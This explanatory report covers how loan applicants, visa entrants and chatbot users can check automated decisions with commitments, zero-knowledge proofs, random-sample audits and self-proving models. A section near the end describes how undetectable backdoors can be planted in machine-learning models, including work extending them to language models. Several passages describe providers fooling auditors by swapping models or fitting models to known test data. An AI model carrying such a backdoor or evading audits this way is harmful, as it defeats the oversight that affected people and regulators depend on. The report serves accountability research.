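# How people affected by automated decisions can verify them, and what cryptographic proofs guarantee

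## Why people cannot check automated decisions, and the tools for checking

Banks, insurers and government agencies use computer models to decide who gets credit, which claims to pay and which tax returns to audit. Other companies run language models on their own servers and send people only the answers. In both cases, people see the outcome but not the computation behind it. Verification here means confirming from the outside a stated fact about that computation, such as which model produced the decision or whether the organisation followed a rule it had announced.

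In this report, the affected person is someone who is the subject of a decision, or who receives an answer, and wants to check it. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and issues the result. Most oversight of providers goes through regulators and auditors whom the affected person never meets. A local check is a test that affected people run on their own devices, without relying on an outside auditor's word. It tests a constraint, which is a precisely stated condition that an output, or the model behind it, is claimed to satisfy. Engineers have built local checks from cryptographic proofs and secure chips, and researchers have devised statistical tests that users can run on a service without the provider's cooperation.

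### A refused loan

A bank might refuse someone a loan after scoring her application with a model it keeps secret, and assure her in the refusal letter that it uses the same fair model for everyone.

She can't work out much from the letter and her copy of the form. A loan officer may have overridden the model, or the bank may have run last year's version, or it may keep a stricter model for her postcode. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system for proving fairness to a bank's customers, calls this last practice "model swapping". The guarantee against it is model uniformity, which means that the provider uses the same committed model for everyone ("committed" is explained below).

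The word "fair" is harder still, because it has several technical meanings. Individual fairness means that people who are alike in the relevant respects receive the same decision. Group fairness means that a statistic such as the approval rate is close to equal across groups. A bank can satisfy one and fail the other, and this letter doesn't specify which one the bank means. Before anyone can check the claim, the bank has to state it as a constraint, such as "changing the sex on this form would not have changed the decision".

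### What an outside audit leaves open

The usual remedy is an audit. In the most common kind, the auditor sends a company, such as a bank, a batch of test applications, records which ones it approves, and compares the approval rates of two groups. The auditor never sees the model. An auditor with access to the model and its training data could learn far more, but Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) argue in *OATH*, a scheme for proving group fairness, that companies won't allow this because it would expose their trade secrets, and that privacy law can forbid it in fields such as medicine.

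One weakness is the choice of test applications, because a model can treat two groups equally on one set of people and unequally on another. A bank that influences the choice can construct what Franzese and colleagues call an "easy" dataset, on which a biased model passes. Knowing the test data in advance may be enough. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can pass on data its maker had already seen and fail on fresh cases from the same population. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving fair-lending statistics to US bank supervisors, includes a sampling procedure meant to stop the bank from cherry-picking records, but the procedure is so far only a proposal.

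The bank can also show the auditor one model and use another on customers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that auditors usually announce themselves or are easy to spot, which makes this deception easier. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements, then deleted the advertisements those searches would have found.

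A bank can also cheat using only its real model, by changing a few of the answers it gives the auditor. Godinot and colleagues calculate that it must change at least (*d* − *ε*) × *n* answers, where *d* is the true gap in approval rates, *ε* is the largest gap the auditor tolerates, and *n* is the size of the smaller group in the test set. Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each group, and tolerates a gap of five percentage points, but the true gap is six. In a group of 200, six points is twelve approvals and five points is ten, so the bank can pass by changing two answers.

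Even if the auditor is competent and the bank is honest, the applicant has only the auditor's word for the result and for the auditor's independence. The audit also covered only a batch of test cases on an earlier date, and nothing in it shows that the bank used the same model when it refused her.

### Procedural regularity

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and legal scholars, starts from a more modest demand than fairness. Under this demand, called procedural regularity, the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies them consistently. The idea comes from due process in US constitutional law. In computing terms, every decision must come from the same policy, and the decision-maker must fix and record that policy before knowing whom it will affect. Anyone with the policy and the inputs should be able to reproduce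 the decision. If the process involves chance, no interested party may control the random numbers.

This is a minimal standard, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A bank that turned down everyone born in March would meet it, as long as the bank set the rule beforehand and never made an exception. But this standard has to be met first, because there is little point in proving that a rule is fair if the bank may have used a different one.

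Kroll and colleagues argue that making a bank publish its source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for checking its decisions. With machine learning, the code mostly describes how the system learns, and the rule that refused an applicant is contained in numbers the system derived from data. Some systems revise those numbers after every decision, so any published version is already out of date. Most importantly, publishing a rule doesn't show that the bank applied it to that applicant. Publication also has drawbacks, because applicants who know the formula can game it, competitors can copy it, and the data behind a decision may include other people's finances. It is also unnecessary, because a bank can prove properties of a model while keeping the model secret.

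They also had doubts about individual checking, because a person has no reason to complain about an exception made in her favour, and discrimination often shows only in a comparison across many people. Both objections apply to any scheme in which each applicant verifies her own case and nobody examines the decisions as a whole.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Checking automated decisions relies mainly on two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short published string that fixes hidden data without revealing it. The data might be a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) compares a commitment to a locked box. A bank writes something down, locks it in the box, hands the box over and keeps the key. Whoever holds the box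 learns nothing about the contents (a property called hiding), and the bank can no longer change them (binding).

To make a commitment, the bank typically feeds the data and a fresh random number into a public scrambling function called a hash, which returns a string of fixed length however big the model is. The random number keeps the data hidden. If the bank committed to the single word "refuse" without one, anyone could hash "approve" and "refuse" and see which matched. The commitment is binding because nobody has a feasible way to find other data that gives the same string, though such data may well exist.

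On its own a commitment doesn't get the applicant far. The bank might have committed to gibberish, or might decline to open the box when she asks, and if it does open the box its model is no longer secret. The second tool deals with this. A zero-knowledge proof is a proof that a statement about hidden data is true, which reveals nothing else about the data. The prover produces it (here the bank) and the verifier checks it (here the applicant, or rather software on her phone). It needs three properties:

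- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability, however the prover cheats.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement, even if she cheats too.

Bamberger and colleagues show how a proof can have all three properties with a story adapted from the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A man claims that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. His friend pulls off a random handful, keeps it hidden, and asks him only how many needles she is holding. If he can count them as he claims, he subtracts the new count from the old and always answers correctly. If he is bluffing, he has to guess. When every handful size from 1 to 100 needles is equally likely, he guesses correctly one time in a hundred, and three times in a row one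 time in a million. His friend learns only the number of needles in her hand, which she could have counted herself, so the number on the tree stays secret.

Proofs about computer programs rely on the same kind of unpredictable challenge, but use algebra instead of needles. The two sides agree on a public checking program, and the prover shows that it knows a hidden input for which that program outputs "yes". For example, to prove that 77 is the product of two primes, the prover would use 7 and 11 as the hidden input. In many modern versions, the prover sends one file that the verifier can check at any time, with no back-and-forth.

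The hidden part can include the reason for a decision. In an example from Princeton CITP's blog post *Accountable Algorithms*, airport security always searches people on a secret list and searches everyone else with a probability of 5%. A traveller could verify that the system had selected her correctly without learning whether she was on the list.

### Redesigning the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues used the US diversity visa lottery as a worked example of the approach. In this lottery, the State Department randomly selects the people who may apply for about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, recounts that the Department received almost 15 million petitions for the 2012 lottery and posted the results on 1 May 2011. People then complained that nearly all the winners had applied in the first two days of the entry period. The Department blamed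 a programming error and declared the results invalid, but about 22,000 winners had already seen that they had been selected. It then reran the lottery, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011).

That error was crude enough for entrants to notice, but they might have missed a subtler or deliberate one. Publishing the software would not have helped, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and a second run would have produced different winners. Publishing the entries would have exposed the entrants, and winners may face reprisals from people who see a win as evidence of secret work for the United States. Publishing anonymous record numbers would not solve the problem either, because an official could attach a winning number to a favoured person afterwards.

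In the redesign, the Department publishes a commitment to its software in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, long before the draw, along with a commitment to all the entries. A fixed procedure computes every "random" number in the draw from a single starting number, called the seed, so the draw can be repeated. To keep anyone from controlling the seed, the Department combines a number it has fixed in advance with one drawn at a public ceremony and with something unique to each entry. After the draw, it issues a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed entries, yields the announced results. Each entrant can then check that the same procedure produced her result and everyone else's, without seeing anyone else's entry.

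Kroll and colleagues identify two remaining gaps. An oversight body still has to read the committed code and confirm that it follows the statute. The Department could also add fake entries and give any visas those entries won to people it chose. Preventing this requires further techniques, which Kroll and colleagues suggest borrowing from electronic voting.

The article describes a design, not a running system. Bitan, Canetti and colleagues later built a proof of concept for a related problem, proving claims about hidden software in criminal cases (*Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, 2022). In late 2025, the State Department put off registration for the 2027 diversity visa lottery without naming an opening date. Registration was still closed on 2 November 2026, after an appeals court had suspended an order to open it, according to the National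 Law Review's *2027 Diversity Visa Lottery Remains on Hold After Ninth Circuit Stay* (2026).

### The loan, step by step

The bank's case is simpler, since it involves no random draw.

1. Commit. Before it takes any applications, the bank computes a commitment *C* from its model's weights *W* and a secret random number *r*. It publishes *C* somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. Decide. The applicant sends in her details, *x*. The bank runs the model on them and gets the decision *y*, a refusal.
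3. Prove. The bank generates a proof of this statement: "I know weights *W* and a number *r* that together give the commitment *C*, and the model with weights *W*, given *x*, outputs *y*." Both sides know *C*, *x* and *y*. Only the bank knows *W* and *r*.
4. Check. The applicant's phone looks up *C* where the bank published it, takes *x* from her own form and *y* from the letter, and runs the public verification program on these and the proof. The program accepts or rejects.

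Suppose the bank had secretly used a harsher model on her. Because the commitment is binding, the bank can't find a random number that makes the harsher weights fit *C*. Because the proof system is sound, the bank has only a negligible chance of getting her phone to accept a false statement. The same is true if the bank ran the right model but misreported the result. The computational burden falls mainly on the bank. Franzese and colleagues note that proving a computation often takes orders of magnitude more work than doing it.

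The phone needs to look up *C* itself because, if it took *C* from the letter, the bank could give each customer a commitment to a different model, with a valid proof for each. Model uniformity therefore depends on everyone checking against the same commitment. A public log, which is an append-only record, is one way to let people confirm that they were all shown the same one.

So far the bank has proved which model it used, but not that the model is fair. To add a fairness constraint, it extends the statement in step 3. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The bank would run the model again on a copy of *x* with only the gender entry changed, and prove that both runs output *y*. This guarantee is narrow because the model could still be relying on other entries that correlate with gender, such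 as gaps in employment.

Applicants may also not know what went into *x*, because banks rarely decide on the application form alone. They also use records that the applicant may never have seen, such as a credit history. Kroll and colleagues propose that the decision-maker commit to the inputs and the outcome as well as the policy, and prove that the three are consistent. This stops the bank from changing the inputs later, but it doesn't ensure that they are true. Bamberger and colleagues warn that a proof run on false data is meaningless for the legal question at stake. For example, if a credit bureau has filed a stranger's default under the applicant's name, the bank can still correctly prove that its model refuses people with that record.

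## What can be proved about an output, and what cannot

### The statement behind a proof

The bank's proof in the loan example has a general form. The public parts are the commitment *c*, the input *x* and the output *y*. (The capital letter *C* now stands for a constraint.) The weights *W* stay secret, along with the random number that the bank mixed into the commitment. If *f_W*(*x*) is the output of the model with weights *W* on input *x*, the provider proves:

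> *c* opens to *W*, and *y* = *f_W*(*x*).

"Opens" means that *W* and the random number, fed into the public hash, give *c*. The provider can also add a constraint *C*(*x*, *y*, *W*), which is a program that answers yes or no:

> *c* opens to *W*, and *y* = *f_W*(*x*), and *C*(*x*, *y*, *W*) = yes.

The reversed-gender test in the loan example is a constraint of this kind. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that the architecture is also public in proofs for language models. Everyone therefore knows how many layers the model has and how they connect, and only the numbers in *W* are hidden.

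Taken literally, the statement is weak because it requires only that suitable weights exist. Many sets of weights share any given *c*, and some of them probably produce whatever *y* the bank wants, but the applicant is protected because the commitment is binding. Proof systems therefore aim for a stronger property called knowledge soundness. As Luck and colleagues define it, if the verifier accepts, the prover must hold weights that satisfy the statement.

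This protection also assumes that the bank has limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on interactive proofs, distinguishes proofs in the strict sense, which are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, from "arguments", which are sound only against provers with a realistic amount of it. A scheme that relies on a hash-based commitment is an argument, because a bank with unlimited computing power could find a second set of weights that matches *c*. Engineers usually call both "proofs".

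A chatbot's language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate rule picks one, often at random. So *f* has to include that rule as well as the model. If the statement lets the provider choose the random numbers, the provider can rerun the model until it gets an answer it likes, then prove that one. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, narrows this freedom by fixing the picking rule and a one-time number in the statement and deriving the random seed from the prompts.

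### Four kinds of claim

People can check many claims about a decision without cryptographic proofs. What they need depends on where the evidence for each claim is.

| Claim | Loan example | Chatbot example | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public rule applied to the person's own data | "We refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income" | "Every quotation in this summary appears in your document" | Recomputing the result |
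| An output with its own certificate | "This mix of our products keeps your repayments under $300 a month" | "Here is a theorem, with a computer-checkable proof" | Running a short checking program |
| A constraint on secret weights or data | "Our committed model refused you, and would have refused a man with the same form" | "The model you paid for wrote this reply" | A commitment and a zero-knowledge proof |
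| A property of a whole population | "We approve women and men at nearly equal rates" | "Our model answers 95% of medical questions correctly" | Many cases, drawn at random |

If a lender publishes the 40% rule, an applicant can check a refusal by dividing her debts by her income. She doesn't need to know what software the lender ran, because a refusal that agrees with the rule is correct under it however the lender reached it. But this works only if the rule settles her case. If her debts are 35% of her income and the lender still refused her, it must have used another rule that she hasn't seen. Random selection is also hard to check. Kroll and colleagues point out that someone chosen for an airport search can know the full selection rule and still wonder whether an official singled her out on a whim.

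### Answers that carry their own proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A chatbot that states a theorem can attach a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. The reader doesn't need a commitment or even the name of the model that wrote the proof, because a wrong proof fails the check whoever wrote it. She does need to confirm that the formal statement matches her question. Software has a similar problem, because a program can provably meet a formal specification that misses what its users wanted. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training models to write verified code, offers ways to narrow the gap between written specifications and verified code but acknowledges that a gap remains.

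Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, asked whether a model can learn to produce certificates for its own answers. They start from a task in which every input *x* has a correct answer, and from a verifier for that task, which is a fast program that people write by hand. The verifier receives the question and the model's answer, may put further questions to the model over several rounds, and then accepts or rejects. It must meet two conditions:

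- Completeness: there is an honest prover that can get the correct answer accepted on every input.
- Soundness: for every input, every wrong answer and every possible prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most *e*, a small number known as the soundness error.

The model's "verifiability" is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer and proof for a question *x* drawn from a given distribution. A model is *β*-self-proving if its verifiability is at least *β*. Such a model must answer correctly with probability at least *β* − *e*, because the probability that it answers wrongly and the verifier still accepts is at most *e*.

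Verifiability is a property of the model and holds only on average. A model that gets 99.8% of questions right still gets about two in a thousand wrong, and a user with a single question can't tell whether hers is one of them. The figure also doesn't cover questions unlike those in the test. Soundness is a property of the verifier, which must reject a wrong answer to any question (except with probability *e*), however unusual, even if someone trained the model to deceive the user.

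Amit and colleagues give two basic ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, they collect exchanges in which an honest prover convinced the verifier, and train the model to reproduce the answer and the proof token by token. They prove that this converges under idealised conditions, including concavity, which real neural networks don't generally satisfy. Their bound on the number of training examples grows with the square of the proof's length. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and the training program adjusts the weights only after the verifier accepts. This method doesn't need example proofs, but the model must already be able to convince the verifier occasionally when training starts, or it has nothing to learn from.

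They tested both on greatest common divisors, using a small language model with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000. The certificate is a pair of multipliers. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and supply −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum is right. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. No multipliers can make a wrong answer pass, so the soundness error is zero.

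| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The best result came from transcript learning with some steps of Euclid's algorithm added to the training examples. Models trained this way also proved answers for pairs of numbers that needed more steps than the examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps. Reinforcement learning was slow, taking four million iterations compared with 100,000 for transcript learning.

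A rejected answer may still be right. The best model failed to prove 4% of its answers, but only 1.4% of its answers were wrong. Since no wrong answer can pass, all the wrong ones were rejected. They made up roughly a third of the rejected answers, and the rest were right answers with faulty proofs. The user can rely on the answers that pass, but she has to discard some right ones.

The method needs a separate model for each task, and each task must have an answer that can be checked. Nobody can write a verifier for the question "Should this person get a loan?" A second language model could serve as the verifier, but this would remove the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which tests this arrangement, warns that such a verifier may reject good arguments or miss flawed ones when the subject is near the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions,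 the verifier's accuracy fell to near chance.

### Claims about hidden weights or data

The refused applicant can't recompute a decision made with secret weights, and there is no independently correct answer that a certificate could confirm. The formal statement is meant for cases like hers. Prototypes that prove individual fairness to a bank's customers, such as FairProof, add a constraint to that statement.

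For chatbots, the basic statement is useful even without a constraint. A provider could route a request to a cheaper model, or an intruder on the server could alter the text, and the reply would still seem competent. FlashProve, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, proves that a specific model generated a specific reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). However, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the proof covers an integer version of the model with no random choice of words, and that a reply generated in the usual way could differ.

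The hidden part can include data as well as weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit of a bank's credit-risk model. The public part of the statement contains a commitment to the model and a commitment to a list of approved input records. The commitment to the list is a Merkle root, a short string that fixes the contents of the list and lets the bank prove that a record is on it without publishing the rest. The auditor can then confirm that the committed model computed the score from an approved record.

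When the weights are public, a proof instead saves people the work of rerunning the model. Anyone can recompute *c* from the published weights, as *Sable* notes, and could in principle rerun the model too, but few people own the hardware to do that for a large model.

The soundness theorem is about a mathematical protocol, not the program that runs on the applicant's phone. FlashProve has a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and the Lean proofs establish that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and that somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand to check.

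### Claims about a whole population

An applicant who is refused can't tell from her own case whether the system approves women and men at equal rates or very unequal ones. To estimate those rates, she would need to see enough other people's cases.

The simplest version is one where each case, once somebody examines it, turns out to be good or bad. A bad case might be a decision that the committed model didn't make. Let *f* be the fraction of bad cases (a number, unrelated to the model *f_W*). A case drawn at random is good with probability 1 − *f*. If an auditor draws *s* cases independently, all of them are good with probability (1 − *f*)ˢ, so the chance of catching at least one bad case is

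> 1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ.

Suppose 1% of the cases are bad and the auditor wants a 99% chance of finding at least one. The chance that *s* checks all miss is 0.99ˢ. For this to be at most 0.01, *s* must be at least ln(0.01) / ln(0.99), or about 458.2, so she needs 459 checks. If all 459 pass, either fewer than 1% of the cases are bad or the checks missed every bad case, which has at most a 1% chance of happening when 1% or more are bad.

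The total number of cases doesn't appear in the formula, so 459 checks work as well for a bank with ten million customers as for one with ten thousand. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to audit language-model services. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and afterwards demands proofs for them, so the provider has to prove only a tiny share of its traffic. If the test recognises a bad case only with probability *p*, then *f* × *p* replaces *f* in the formula. In the paper's example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects only 1% of those, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once.

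An auditor who never draws the same case twice does slightly better. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026), which concerns checks on stored data, gives the exact probability of catching at least one bad case as one minus the fraction of possible samples of a given size that contain only good cases. The difference matters when the sample is a large share of the total. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 stored files, ten of them altered, in which a random sample of 300 caught at least one altered file 97% of the time, compared with the 95% given by the simple formula.

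If only one of the thousand files is altered, the same sample catches it just 30% of the time. Similarly, if an applicant fears that the bank made an exception for her alone, a sample of 459 out of a million decisions will include hers in only about one audit in two thousand. Even if one decision in 10,000 is bad, a 99% chance of catching one takes about 46,000 checks. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the provider cheats to save money and so must cheat often, on at least 10% of requests in their threat model. That assumption is reasonable for a company that substitutes a cheaper model, but poor for a loan officer with a grudge against one applicant.

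The formula also fails if the provider can influence or predict which cases are drawn. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes a way to select cases without relying on any one participant's honesty. Customers who check their own decisions also form a sample, but it is random only if the bank can't predict who will check.

### Where a valid proof stops

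A bank could commit to a model that refuses everyone over fifty, run it faithfully, and issue a valid proof with every refusal. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that proofs about a model's output establish that the computation matches the committed weights, but not how the provider obtained those weights. Proofs of training show that the weights came from a declared learning procedure run on committed data. Applied directly, they are impractical for large language models because the computation to be proved grows with model size and the number of training steps. Even with such a proof, a provider that trained correctly on bad data would still have a bad model.

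The statement can include "and the decision is a good one" only if *C*, which has to be a program that outputs yes or no, can test for that. Nobody has a program that does this for truthfulness in general. A provider can substitute a condition that a program can test, such as whether every document the chatbot cites exists, or whether a second model rated the answer accurate. The user then learns only that the substitute condition was met. Loan refusals are also hard to test, because the natural test is whether the applicant would have repaid, and a refused applicant never gets the chance to show this.

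A proof also doesn't make the input true, as the stranger's default in the applicant's credit file showed. Chatbots raise a related problem because providers often put instructions or retrieved documents before the user's question, so the model receives a longer *x* than the user typed. If the statement covers only the user's text, it is false and an honest provider can't prove it. If it covers the additions through a commitment, the user can confirm that the model ran on an input beginning with hidden text, but not whether that text included an instruction to recommend the provider's own products.

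A proof also covers only the decision it comes with. The bank could run the committed model for most applicants and let an official decide a few cases by hand, sending those people an ordinary letter without a proof. To catch this, applicants have to treat a missing proof as a failed check, which makes sense only if the bank has promised a proof with every decision. Companies can't yet make such a promise for chatbots in general. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, according to Infobae, and real conversations are often much longer.

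### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A model can contain a fault that its owner doesn't know about. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism with a secret key. Anyone with the key can change a decision by altering the application very slightly, so the company could quietly sell approvals. The question is whether any test the bank runs before using the model would reveal the backdoor.

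Goldwasser and colleagues prove two theorems, which differ in what the bank can see. In both, "efficient" means running in polynomial time, the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible".

- With query access only: assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Then for every training procedure there is a way to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help an outsider to produce new ones.
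- With full access to the model: assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Then for one particular training method, random Fourier features, there is a backdoor that no efficient test can detect even with a complete description of the trained model. This holds for any distribution of data.

The assumption in the query-only theorem is among the safest in cryptography, since commitments and digital signatures depend on it too. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers is based on lattice problems.

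The full-access theorem is much narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, unlike the large pre-trained models in use today. Later theoretical work extends such backdoors to language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger form of hiding that doesn't depend on limits to the examiner's computing power. These results mean that a clean test result can't rule out a backdoor in general, but they don't imply that backdoors are common or that every backdoor escapes detection.

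Proofs about outputs don't help against a backdoor, because the company commits to the model with the backdoor already in it, and every later proof is valid. Even with a proof of training, the company can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so the bank would have to supply those itself or get them from several independent servers. The bank must also specify the whole training procedure. If it is paying for the company's expertise, it has no agreed procedure to check against. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse adding random noise to each input and averaging the results, a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. It works if the secret alterations are small compared with the noise, but the company may know how much noise to expect and make the alterations larger.

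The applicant's phone takes *x* from her own copy of the form, so the check fails if somebody altered her application to trigger a refusal. The check can't show her whether other people have bought approvals.

### Auditing the model once and proving each decision

One reply to most of these objections is that a proof doesn't have to show that the model is good. An auditor can examine the committed model once, as thoroughly as anyone likes, and the proofs can then tie each later decision to that model. In Luck and colleagues' version, the auditor may sign the commitment to a model that passed, and each customer checks her proof against that commitment, which prevents the bank from swapping models after the audit. Evaluators of language models similarly can't currently confirm that the model they tested is the one being served. Infobae's list of possible FlashProve users includes regulators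 who permit only approved models.

How much the customer gains depends on what the audit established. Many cryptographic audits cover only a fixed set of test cases, which the provider may have seen in advance. Luck and colleagues certified one model at over 99% accuracy on the audit data, but it scored below 30% on fresh cases. They examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to a provider that tailors its model to the test cases.

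In their remedy, the provider first commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, and the provider proves how the committed model did on them. Because the commitment came first, the provider can't have fitted the model to the sample, and ordinary statistics apply. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t* and allows a margin *δ*, passing any model whose error rate on *n* cases is at most *t* + *δ*. The chance of failing a model that meets the target is then at most 2e^(−2*nδ*²), and so is the chance of passing one whose true error rate exceeds *t* + 2*δ*. With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, both chances are below one in a thousand. If the target is 5%, a model with 7% errors in the sample passes, and the auditor can be confident that its true error rate is no higher than 9%. Halving the margin takes 40,000 cases. These samples are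 far larger than 459 because measuring a rate precisely is harder than finding one bad case.

Luck and colleagues work out a similar guarantee for the gap in approval rates between two groups. For language models, *zkLLMPoT* offers a way to prove the result of running an auditor's chosen evaluation on committed weights.

Each new version of the model needs a new commitment and a fresh test sample, because a provider that learns much of the test data can prepare its next model for it. The guarantee covers only cases like those the auditor drew, and the bank's applicants may be quite different after a recession. The customer no longer has to take the bank's word that it used the audited model, but she still takes the auditor's word that it drew the test cases fairly and that the standard was sensible.

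The guarantee is also an average, so it offers little protection against a backdoor, which by design almost never shows up in a random sample. It does not protect small groups either. A model with a true error rate of 9% could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 9% of applicants, and the bank could attach a valid proof to each of those decisions.

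## How a proof of a model's computation works

A proof is a file that the bank sends and the applicant's phone accepts or rejects. To make the file, the bank rewrites its model in whole numbers, turns each layer into equations, and commits to the numbers that appear in them. It proves the matrix multiplications with a protocol called sumcheck, and most of the other operations by looking values up in tables. Finally, it replaces the phone's random questions with the output of a hash function, so the two don't have to exchange messages while the proof is being made. Most open-source systems that can handle large language models work roughly this way, and *Sable* describes one such design in full, for models with about 30 billion parameters.

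### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which the computer rounds the result of every operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the server's software and on how many requests it is processing together. If this changes one token, every later token can change too. A proof shows that two quantities are exactly equal, so the provider needs an integer version of the model, a copy that uses whole-number arithmetic and gives the same result on every run.

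In *Sable*'s integer version, every weight is a whole number from −127 to 127, with its scale set by a separately stored power of two. When a result grows too large, the program divides it by a power of two and rounds by a fixed rule. It looks up values of exponentials and other curved functions in precomputed tables.

The copy doesn't behave exactly like the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The provider has to serve the integer copy because the proof doesn't cover answers from the original. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes to avoid the copy by proving that each operation of the ordinary floating-point run followed stated rounding rules. Across about 3.8 million pieces of computation from five models, these checks never rejected an honest result. In any such scheme,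 however, looser rules also make it easier for a dishonest provider to alter results undetected.

### Equations over a finite field

The provider next writes the computation as equations over a finite field. The simplest kind of finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, with results that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 50 + 60 = 13. Division also gives a whole number, so 1 divided by 10 is 68, because 10 × 68 = 680, which is one more than a multiple of 97. *Sable* uses the prime 2,130,706,433, which is small enough for each number to fit in a single machine word.

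Proof systems use fields because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. Two different straight lines, for instance, meet at most once, so if someone picks one of the 97 points at random, the chance that the lines agree there is at most 1 in 97. A proof system turns the claim "this computation is correct" into claims that certain polynomials are equal, then tests them at random points.

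The equations can check a result without retracing how the provider calculated it. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of flaws in deployed proof systems, gives the example of proving that a secret number *x* isn't zero. The prover supplies another number *h*, and the equation is *x* × *h* = 1, which has no solution when *x* is zero. Similarly, to prove that 1,234 divided by 8 and rounded down is 154, the prover supplies 154 and the remainder 2. One equation checks that 1,234 = 8 × 154 + 2, and a separate check confirms that the remainder is between 0 and 7. Cryptographers call the full set of secret values the witness. It includes the weights, every intermediate result and these helper numbers.

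An equation can hold in the field and still be false in ordinary arithmetic. For example, 10 × 10 = 3 modulo 97. The provider therefore also has to prove that no quantity is large enough to wrap around. In *Sable*, the longest sum in an ordinary layer has 32,768 terms, each at most 127 × 127, so the sum can't exceed about 529 million, a quarter of the prime.

### Committing to weights and intermediate values

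The provider must commit to the witness before it sees any random challenge, or it could adjust the numbers to fit the challenge. The simple hash in the loan example fixed the weights, but the bank could open it only by revealing all of them. A proof needs a commitment that the provider can open in part, by revealing one value or one weighted combination of values and showing that it matches the commitment.

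The provider can do this with a Merkle tree. It hashes each piece of data, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until only one hash remains. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. To reveal one piece, the provider sends it along with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. With a million pieces, the path has 20 steps.

A few random checks on raw data would almost certainly miss one altered weight, so the provider encodes the data before building the tree. It treats a list of *N* numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's values at 2*N* points, an encoding called a Reed–Solomon code. Two different such polynomials agree at fewer than *N* points, so changing even one weight changes more than half of the encoded values. A small number of random checks can then expose a mismatch. *Sable*'s verifier checks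 153 random places in each column of weights.

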